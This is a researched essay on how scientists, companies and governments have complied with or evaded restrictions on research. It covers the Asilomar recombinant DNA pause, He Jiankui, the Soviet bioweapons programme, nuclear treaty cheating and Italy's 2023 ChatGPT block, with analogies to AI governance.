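In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain genetic experiments, and there is no record of anyone refusing. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which is DNA cut from one organism and joined to DNA from another. Scientists usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. Since then, scientists, city councillors, funding agencies and national governments have all restricted genetic research in different ways. Most of these rules bound people in the same profession, so comparing them gives some idea of how much it matters who makes a rule.

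### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

The concern began in 1971, when Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into bacteria. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a colleague telephoned Berg to object, because the species of bacteria he planned to use lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources, and biologists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy chose Berg to lead that work.

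The resulting appeal, known as the Berg letter, asked scientists to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. It asked them only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA, so much of the field could carry on. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the letter was pompous.

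Many other scientists protested too, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a scientist could have broken the pause unnoticed. But biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

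In February 1975 about 150 biologists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California to decide how work could resume. Berg had chosen the participants, who included several scientists from the Soviet Union, which was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. On the third evening, lawyers warned the biologists about lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up controlling their research. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show they could finish the job themselves.

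On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement, which allowed most work to resume under safeguards. One was James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. Another was Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, who said he could not support wording he had not seen.

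The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, almost immediately adopted the statement as interim rules. Its full guidelines, issued in June 1976, assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and required weakened bacteria or viruses for some work. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, by which time most biologists thought the danger was small.

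### Why compliance was high

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violations of the voluntary pause and only two violations of the guidelines that replaced it. Cook-Deegan explains that scientists were at first worried about the hazards, and later realised that a breach could damage public trust in them. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could also lose their NIH grants, and Congress was considering stricter laws. The pause itself lasted only about seven months. All of these conditions applied at once, so the high compliance does not show that scientists obeyed because they had written the rules themselves. But some privately funded researchers, who had no NIH money to lose, also followed the guidelines.

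Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School complied with the guidelines without agreeing with them. He had helped write them, but he called the dangers "imaginary" and complained about the rules in public. In 1977 an environmental group found that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA funding for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that the problem was paperwork and that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout. Thomas may have complied because he saw the committee as legitimate, having agreed to sit on it, but he may also have feared losing his grants.

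The first real breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), during a race to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had recently arrived from Germany, copied the rat gene using pBR322, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. An NIH committee had provisionally approved pBR322 in January 1977, but the rules also required the NIH's director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. Ullrich heard about the approval by telephone, at third hand, and apparently did not understand that certification was a separate step. He learned this on 4 February, but the work evidently continued, and he had the gene by early March.

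Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his laboratory had discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with an NIH-certified carrier, and in May UCSF announced its success without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists wondered how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar work. The journal *Science* exposed the breach that September. UCSF and the NIH investigated but took no further action, and a federal judge later questioned how thorough they had been.

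Nothing in this account suggests that Ullrich thought the rules unfair. He was in a race, and pBR322 was the best tool available. UCSF had reason to keep quiet afterwards, because Congress was debating new laws and news of a violation might have encouraged it to pass them. The breach caused no known harm, and later tests showed that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives.

Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. Racing drivers will hold their positions under a caution flag for a few laps, he writes, but would react differently to a permanent limit on their engines. AI developers may likewise accept a short pause on training models more readily than a permanent cap on compute.

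### Rules made by the public

Many people outside biology thought the scientists had no right to settle the matter among themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included several biologists, sent the Asilomar meeting a letter demanding public participation. The organisers handed out copies but held no formal discussion of it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

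*CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the people who wrote the rules stood to gain most from lenient ones and left ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Scientists may therefore have accepted the rules partly because nobody else had been able to make them stricter. AI companies that pause their own work are open to the same criticism.

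Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, soon made its own rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how plans for a P3 laboratory at Harvard alarmed the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, in 1976. The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. On the board's advice, the council then made the NIH guidelines binding in the city, banned P4 work and added safety requirements.

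Biologists resented Cambridge's restrictions much more than the rules they had made themselves. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT that the city was forbidding research that the NIH allowed. Some biologists moved their experiments. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays in Cambridge, did important cloning work at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. Thomas Maniatis left for Cold Spring Harbor in New York, where security was tighter, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Other Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and elsewhere, partly because Harvard had not finished its own P3 laboratory. These scientists were escaping the city's politics, and since at least some of them moved to more secure buildings, relocating probably did not make each experiment more dangerous.

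Biotechnology companies were even freer to move because they did not depend on universities or NIH grants. In California, Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville because it expected Berkeley to impose rules. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. Biogen, founded in 1978 by scientists from several countries, put laboratories in more than one country so that no single government could stop its work.

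Yet in 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, partly to be near Harvard and MIT, but its internal papers also listed the city's rules as an advantage. Cambridge had already fought over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring towns might still ban it. Biogen helped the city restore its ordinance, which the council had repealed by accident in 1978. The company accepted inspections and fees but refused to let the city reconsider its whole permit every year. A second company, the Genetics Institute, faced hostile residents in Somerville and Boston, neither of which had rules, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

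About 90 communities in the Boston area had passed such rules by 2024, and the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. The universities probably explain much of that concentration. Still, a local restriction that biologists had resented did not drive the industry away, and companies came to prefer it to uncertainty.

### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

The second known breach of the NIH guidelines was deliberate. In May 1979 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked the university's ethics board to let him treat inherited blood disorders by putting new genes into patients' bone-marrow cells. No scientist is known to have tried genetic engineering on a person before. Cline resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The board let him exclude direct rivals as reviewers and eventually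 consulted four experts, who all called the experiment premature.

In July 1980, while the board was still deciding, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline had told both patients, and the hospital in Israel, that he would not use recombinant DNA, but then used it anyway. When rumours reached the NIH, one of its ethicists called Cline, who denied doing the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October, and Cline asked his UCLA colleagues to keep quiet about the recombinant DNA.

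Cline had moved his work abroad, and he concealed it even from people in the countries where he did it. American rules still applied to him there because UCLA had agreed to apply federal protections for human subjects to its researchers wherever they worked. Cline resigned as head of his department, and the NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he had to attach the NIH's findings to some of his funding applications.

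Cline said he had acted for the patients' benefit. Cook-Deegan doubts this, because Cline had misled them, had little evidence from animals that the treatment would work, and could have offered a more promising drug therapy. Both women later received the drug therapy and lived for more than a decade. Cline's department had clashed with the ethics board several times, so he may have resented the board. But his secrecy about competitors suggests ambition, and a friendlier board would still have had to tell him to wait.

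### He Jiankui's edited babies

In 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other biologists proposed a worldwide moratorium on making heritable changes to human genes. Editing an embryo changes almost every cell in the resulting child, who can pass the changes on. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the children resistant to HIV.

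Chinese law was less clear than the scientific consensus. A 2003 health ministry rule forbade altering the genes of embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. AP's *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies* reported that China outlawed human cloning but not gene editing specifically. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui and two colleagues, none of whom was a qualified doctor, with practising medicine illegally. In 2021, China made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right.

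According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), He Jiankui's team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women gave birth to three babies in all. All three defendants pleaded guilty. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. His two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

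He Jiankui kept the experiment secret from the public but not from other scientists. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist he hired listed about 60 people outside the study who had known about or suspected the experiment. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician (RNZ, 2019).

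The American Nobel laureate Craig Mello was one of those who knew about He Jiankui's experiment. In April 2018 He Jiankui emailed him about a pregnancy under the heading "Success!". Mello objected that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to hear any more, but he remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company (emails summarised in Newser's *US Nobelist Knew About Gene-Edited Babies*). Some who stayed silent said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended (Kofler, 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*).

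Most of these people did not work for He Jiankui and some strongly disapproved of the experiment, but none exposed it in time to prevent the births. An AI regulator that relies on insiders would have to tell them where to report and protect those who reported.

He Jiankui does not seem to have acted out of resentment. The court said that the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", though KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* notes that the trial was closed, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. He Jiankui also hired a publicist, which suggests that he wanted recognition, since someone who wanted only to escape a rule would have had no reason to prepare an announcement. In a video released that November, he said, perhaps sincerely, that families needed the technology and that he would take the criticism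 for them. He may also have thought that no criminal law applied, but a researcher who believed he was following the rules would not have needed a forged certificate.

### Pausing research by withholding money

The US government has often restricted genetic research by refusing to pay for it. It did not fund research on in vitro fertilisation for most of the period from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s. Many scientists thought this unwise, but Cook-Deegan finds that laboratories with federal money almost always complied. The research continued openly and legally at private centres, which paid for it with patients' fees and donations. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

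In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later exempted roughly half. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky proposals individually.

Some critics say the pause drove the research abroad, particularly to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. During the pause, the institute studied bat coronaviruses with NIH money received through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. Some of this work involved making hybrid viruses. But the NIH had awarded the grant a few months before the pause began, so the pause cannot have been the reason for the grant.

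The 2014 US pause on funding gain-of-function research also covered NIH money spent in other countries. The NIH let the Wuhan experiments continue because it judged that they fell outside the pause's definition, and critics still dispute that judgement. If the critics are right, the NIH failed to apply its own rule to a distant laboratory, which is different from American researchers moving their work to escape the rule. Dutch scientists had already made bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011, so the existence of foreign research does not show that the pause drove work abroad. A better test would compare the number of such projects inside and outside the United States before and after 2014.

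In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight. He also suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy, and told them to plan how to govern research done without federal money. That last instruction addresses a weakness of the IVF ban, which did not cover privately funded work. A funding pause would also do little to restrain frontier AI companies, which pay for training mostly with private money.

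### Embryo-editing companies

Private investors are now also testing the limits on embryo editing. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which in practice prevents such trials in the United States. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had looked for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The company had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it was first studying whether editing could be safe. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has reportedly considered working in Honduras.

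These reports show that the founders are interested in moving to a permissive country, not that they have moved or treated a patient there. They may well think the American restriction is wrong, but they also hope to prevent inherited disease and build a business. They would have reason to go abroad even if they thought Congress had treated them fairly.

The penalties that hurt Cline would have much less effect on a start-up with private backers. Cline depended on a university post, NIH grants and the good opinion of other scientists, and lost some of each. The start-up can do without a university post or NIH grants, and its investors may not care much what other scientists think.

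## Secret weapons programmes under the biological and nuclear treaties

Governments are even harder to punish than start-ups with private backers, and several have secretly worked on weapons they had promised by treaty not to build. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives all its members the same obligations, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The Soviet Union broke the biological treaty with a programme that employed about twice as many people as Iraq's secret nuclear programme. This suggests that unfairness is not the main reason for secret development, since governments would then have cheated more under the nuclear treaty.

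### An equal rule with no inspections

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty that would commit other countries to do the same. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but that the Americans and Soviets left both out of the final text they negotiated. The treaty forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972.

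Soviet leaders had little reason to call the Biological Weapons Convention unfair. They had helped write it, it bound the United States equally, and the United States was already destroying its stockpile. But at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. Given that timing, resentment of the treaty probably did not cause the breach.

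The new programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat. A large part of it belonged to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but answered to an army directorate. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the cover was plausible because the country had a large biotechnology industry making medicines and food supplements.

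The best-known figures for the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head from 1988 until shortly before he left for the United States in 1992. In testimony to Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998), he put the whole programme at more than 60,000 people, about 32,000 of them at Biopreparat, and described stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax. Leitenberg, who worked with Zilinskas to interview many former weapons scientists, counts 40 to 50 facilities in all. He found no evidence for one of Alibek's more alarming claims, that the Soviet Union had germ warheads for intercontinental missiles, so Alibek's figures also deserve some caution.

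### How Biopreparat stayed hidden

Zilinskas writes that the Soviet government classified the biological programme more strictly than its nuclear one, because only the biological one was about to become illegal. In the memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek recalls carrying two internal passports, one showing his military rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. Officials also prepared innocent explanations for particular projects. International rules allowed only two laboratories to keep the smallpox virus, and the Soviet one did no weapons research. In the late 1980s Alibek oversaw a plan to move its collection to a weapons institute, to give the institute an official reason to hold the virus.

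An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed people living downwind. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, and that officials met in Moscow that July to prepare an answer for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to give his American counterpart. The answer included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

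Western experts visited some of the Soviet biological weapons programme's sites in January 1991. Alibek says the Soviets hid what they could, but the visitors left more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but Russia later denied it again and has never opened its military biological laboratories to outsiders.

Tens of thousands of people kept Biopreparat secret for about 17 years. Most knew only their own part of the work, the security police watched them, and they could not easily leave the country or talk to a journalist. Engineers at an AI company in a democracy would be much freer to speak, but an authoritarian state might keep an AI project secret for as long as Biopreparat was.

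### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

A rule that formally treats both sides equally can still seem unfair to people who believe the other side is ignoring it. Alibek and Handelman write, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

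In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and could check whether the Americans had stopped their programme. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas he found dust on the floor and an abandoned notebook dated 1973. A Soviet colonel stopped the bus to climb a suspicious metal tower, which was a water tower. Alibek concluded that the Americans had stopped. His superior at Biopreparat nevertheless added a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit proved the opposite, and the army recommended continuing the Soviet programme.

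Alibek now thinks the most senior Soviet officials must have known all along that the Americans had no programme, since Soviet intelligence had never found real evidence of one. If so, the scientists sincerely believed the Americans were cheating, but officials used that belief partly to motivate them.

The United States had itself encouraged the suspicion. From the mid-1960s, the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their book, called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced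 an existing Soviet belief. The operation may also have led to a large increase in Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

Leitenberg later told Congress, based on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the operation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he had seen contain no mention of the false information, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Both conclusions could be right, since false intelligence might have influenced what the programme made without being the reason the programme existed.

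Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

- an existing weapons programme that could grow
- a civilian industry to hide behind
- scientists who wanted money for modern biology
- generals keen to copy any Western technology
- fear of war with the United States and China
- a good chance of keeping the secret

The Soviet scientists wanted funding for their field and were not acting on a grievance against the treaty. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. He is said to have cared little about biological weapons himself.

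Fear probably explains more of the Soviet programme than a sense of unfairness does, though a Soviet general worried about a hidden American arsenal may have felt both. Weak verification explains why the government could sign the treaty and continue the programme, but it is less clear that inspections would have stopped the work. If Britain's inspection clause had survived, the Soviet Union might have refused to sign, and other countries would at least have known its position. Negotiators of an AI treaty could face the same choice between a strict text with few members and a weak one that everybody signs.

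### The two classes of the nuclear treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and all five states still have nuclear weapons.

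Indian governments have long objected to this arrangement, which Indian politicians and diplomats call "nuclear apartheid". India never signed the treaty, so it did not violate it by exploding what it called a peaceful device in 1974 or by openly testing weapons in 1998. It hid the preparations for both tests but opposed the treaty publicly. India also had reasons besides principle. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later.

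Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the countries that also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with France and China, which declined to join at first. Israel has never officially confirmed its arsenal, and South Africa built six bombs in secret before dismantling them. Neither was breaking the treaty at the time, so a government can have reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding sanctions or an attack, even when no rule binds it.

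Unlike India, Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and then broke it in secret. Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It gave up its weapons programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain. Israeli intelligence had not detected the programme, according to the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*.

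A government that plans to cheat on a weapons treaty has good reason to join it and avoid criticising it publicly. Membership brings a respectable record and access to civilian technology, while a loud refusal like India's attracts attention. The most vocal critics of a rule are therefore not necessarily the most likely to break it secretly.

### Whether resentment of the bargain affects compliance

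Many treaty members without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) weighed the arguments for and against the view that this affects support for non-proliferation, but did not run a statistical test. He concluded that other countries tend to support non-proliferation more when nuclear-weapon states show commitment to disarmament, but that many other factors also affect what governments decide.

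A policy brief from the Belfer Center sets out the case against this view. Critics argue that the United States and Russia have already cut their arsenals substantially with no noticeable increase in support. Some expect disarmament to backfire, because allies that rely on American protection might want their own weapons if the United States gave up too many.

Even if Knopf is right, a government can withhold support for the treaty and still comply with it. A government that resents the bargain may vote against stricter inspections or delay sanctions without ever considering a bomb. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, partly out of frustration with the five. Austria, Ireland and Mexico were among its leading supporters, and nobody suspects them of building nuclear weapons. They pursued their grievance openly, as did the programmers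 who sued over encryption.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. But Iraq had no covert weapons programme at the time, according to *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources. A USC Dornsife article quotes Braut-Hegghammer calling Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability "both directionless and disorganized". She found that the strike triggered a covert programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

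The table compares the two programmes. Its figures for staff and money come from Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), not from Braut-Hegghammer, and trace back to the political scientist Dan Reiter.

| | Before the strike | After the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Possible bomb material | Plutonium from the reactor | Enriched uranium |
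| Outside observers | French technicians and IAEA inspectors | None at the secret sites |

The encyclopedia article *Operation Opera* quotes an Iraqi participant who gave very similar numbers, so the comparison may rest on one insider's estimate. The later figures have better support. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that David Kay, who led inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, told the US Senate that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved. The programme was first valued at about $5 billion, and that estimate later doubled. However, according to exportcontrols.info, probably only a few hundred of the scientists and technicians were key people.

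Iraq's spending also grew more than its determination did, because it had bought Osirak from France but had to build its enrichment plants largely by itself and in secret. One of its enrichment methods used giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had abandoned this method soon after the Second World War, and much of the design was in declassified American documents.

Foreign governments learned the details of Iraq's secret nuclear programme only after the 1991 war (Messmer, 2024, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*). Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout, and the IAEA continued to inspect it. But in practice the inspectors visited sites that Iraq had declared, and Iraq did not declare its new sites.

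### Anger at the strike

Iraq provides unusually direct evidence of resentment. Imad Khadduri, a scientist who worked on the programme before 1981, says he and his colleagues had refused to build weapons for Saddam Hussein. He recalls in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* that the bombing made them so angry that they became willing to do military work. Another Iraqi said colleagues were almost queuing up to help. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, quoted by TRT World, thinks the scientists' new commitment was worth more to Saddam than the reactor had been.

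These accounts fit Sherman's theory of defiance better than anything in the Soviet case, because the scientists were reacting to a punishment they had already suffered and thought unjust. But the accounts also flatter the people who gave them, who worked for a dictator and may have had little choice. The scientists were angry with Israel for bombing them, and in these statements none of them blamed the treaty for dividing its members into two classes.

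Fear of another attack is the simplest explanation for the secrecy. Anger may explain why scientists were willing to help, but Saddam made the decision, and the strike had shown him how vulnerable Iraq was. Iran seems to have reasoned similarly. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how, between October 2023 and January 2025, Iranian leaders came to think that showing off their nuclear programme might invite an attack. They quietly advanced their weapons work while trying to reduce tensions. Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

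### Whether the strike bought time

Defenders of the Osirak strike argue that it may have kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the 1991 war. Without it, they say, American troops might have faced a nuclear-armed Saddam in Kuwait. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, sets out this view and disputes it, using Iraqi scientists' accounts. He thinks the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The article on Hot Air adds that Iraq might have needed until the 1990s to make enough plutonium for one bomb, and that the French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed. France had also promised to shut down the reactor if it found signs of weapons work.

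Braut-Hegghammer's findings partly support the defenders. The new route was harder and the programme was very inefficient. Carpenter and Grufman, who summarise her article, add that secrecy itself slowed the work. But ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, and it was the war that stopped the programme.

The disagreement is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq was already at war with Iran, so he might have started a weapons programme within a few years anyway, in which case the strike delayed it. If he would otherwise have stayed undecided, Israel created the danger it was trying to remove. In either case, the strike led Iraq to replace a reactor that foreigners could watch with plants they did not know about.

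### How many countries got the bomb

Non-proliferation has been more successful than the cases of Iraq, Libya and the countries outside the treaty suggest. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored having a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (two summaries of the study give different figures), and ten, about a third of the 31, obtained deliverable weapons.

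Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 20 to 25 that some in the 1960s predicted could soon have them. Scheinman (2021) notes that the total had not changed in 30 years, because North Korea joined the group as South Africa left it. Of these nine countries and South Africa, only North Korea built nuclear weapons after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

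These numbers do not show how much the treaty achieved. Bleek's count begins decades before the treaty existed, and several countries got the bomb before 1968. Scheinman credits a widely shared norm against proliferation and the rules that uphold it, but also cooperation between the major powers and American promises to defend allies. An ally under American protection can think the treaty unfair and still have little reason to break it.

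## Bans on using AI, by governments, suppliers and employers

Researchers have measured fairly directly how people respond to bans on using AI, whereas nobody could survey the staff of a secret weapons programme while it was running. The studies cover programmers, scientists, office workers and students who wanted to use a model that already existed. They show how people behave when evasion is easy, because using a forbidden chatbot takes only a browser and a few minutes. They are much weaker evidence about companies that would have to develop a model in secret.

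### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. ChatGPT became unavailable there the next day. The authority objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the authority's president issued the order alone, as a matter of urgency, and that the authority ratified it on 8 April.

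Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, published on 12 April, lists the authority's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask users their age and plan a stronger age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to these concerns.

The order applied to OpenAI, which stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy and negotiated. Like the American nursing homes that faced a ban on new admissions, OpenAI could end the restriction by fixing the problem. The order did not apply to users, so Italians who still reached ChatGPT were evading the block without disobeying the order.

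To see how the block affected programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub publishes a record of what its users do in public projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky could have compared Italian output before and after the block, but Easter was approaching and people might have been working less anyway. They therefore also measured the change over the same days in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT was still available, and subtracted it from the Italian change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

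effect of the block = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

In an invented example, the share of users who produce code on a given day rises from 23% to 25% in Italy and from 23% to 24% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the block is the difference between the two rises, one percentage point. The method assumes that without the block, Italian output would have changed as it did in the other countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no clear sign that less experienced Italian users were diverging from the others before the block. They also found no similar pattern when they repeated the analysis as if the block had started a week earlier, or when they looked at the week before Easter 2022.

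Their 2024 paper found that the block had no significant effect on Italian users' output overall. Experienced developers, whose accounts dated from before 2017, produced about as much as before, though they may have closed slightly fewer bug reports and other listed tasks. Less experienced users produced more. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The 2024 paper replaces an April 2023 version, which covered about 8,000 users, and does not repeat its finding that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

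ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners may have lost time to errors they could not spot. It may also have distracted them. The block must have kept some people away from ChatGPT, because it could hardly have changed their output otherwise. Coding models are far better now, so a similar block today would probably hurt developers more and give them a stronger reason to get round it.

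The evidence on evasion is weaker. In the days after the block, Italians searched Google more often for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence tentative. They had no daily figures for VPN use, and neither measure shows how many people in Italy kept using ChatGPT.

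Developers complained online that ChatGPT had become essential to their daily work and that losing it would make Italian businesses less competitive. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite the same Italian programming site for both the worry about competitiveness and instructions for bypassing the block. The complaints were about inconvenience and lost business, not how the authority had reached its decision. Many developers also had a lawful substitute in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology and was still available.

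### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it did not offer the service in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. China's government added its own restrictions. OpenAI enforced its limits by requiring an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account, but users could fake their location.

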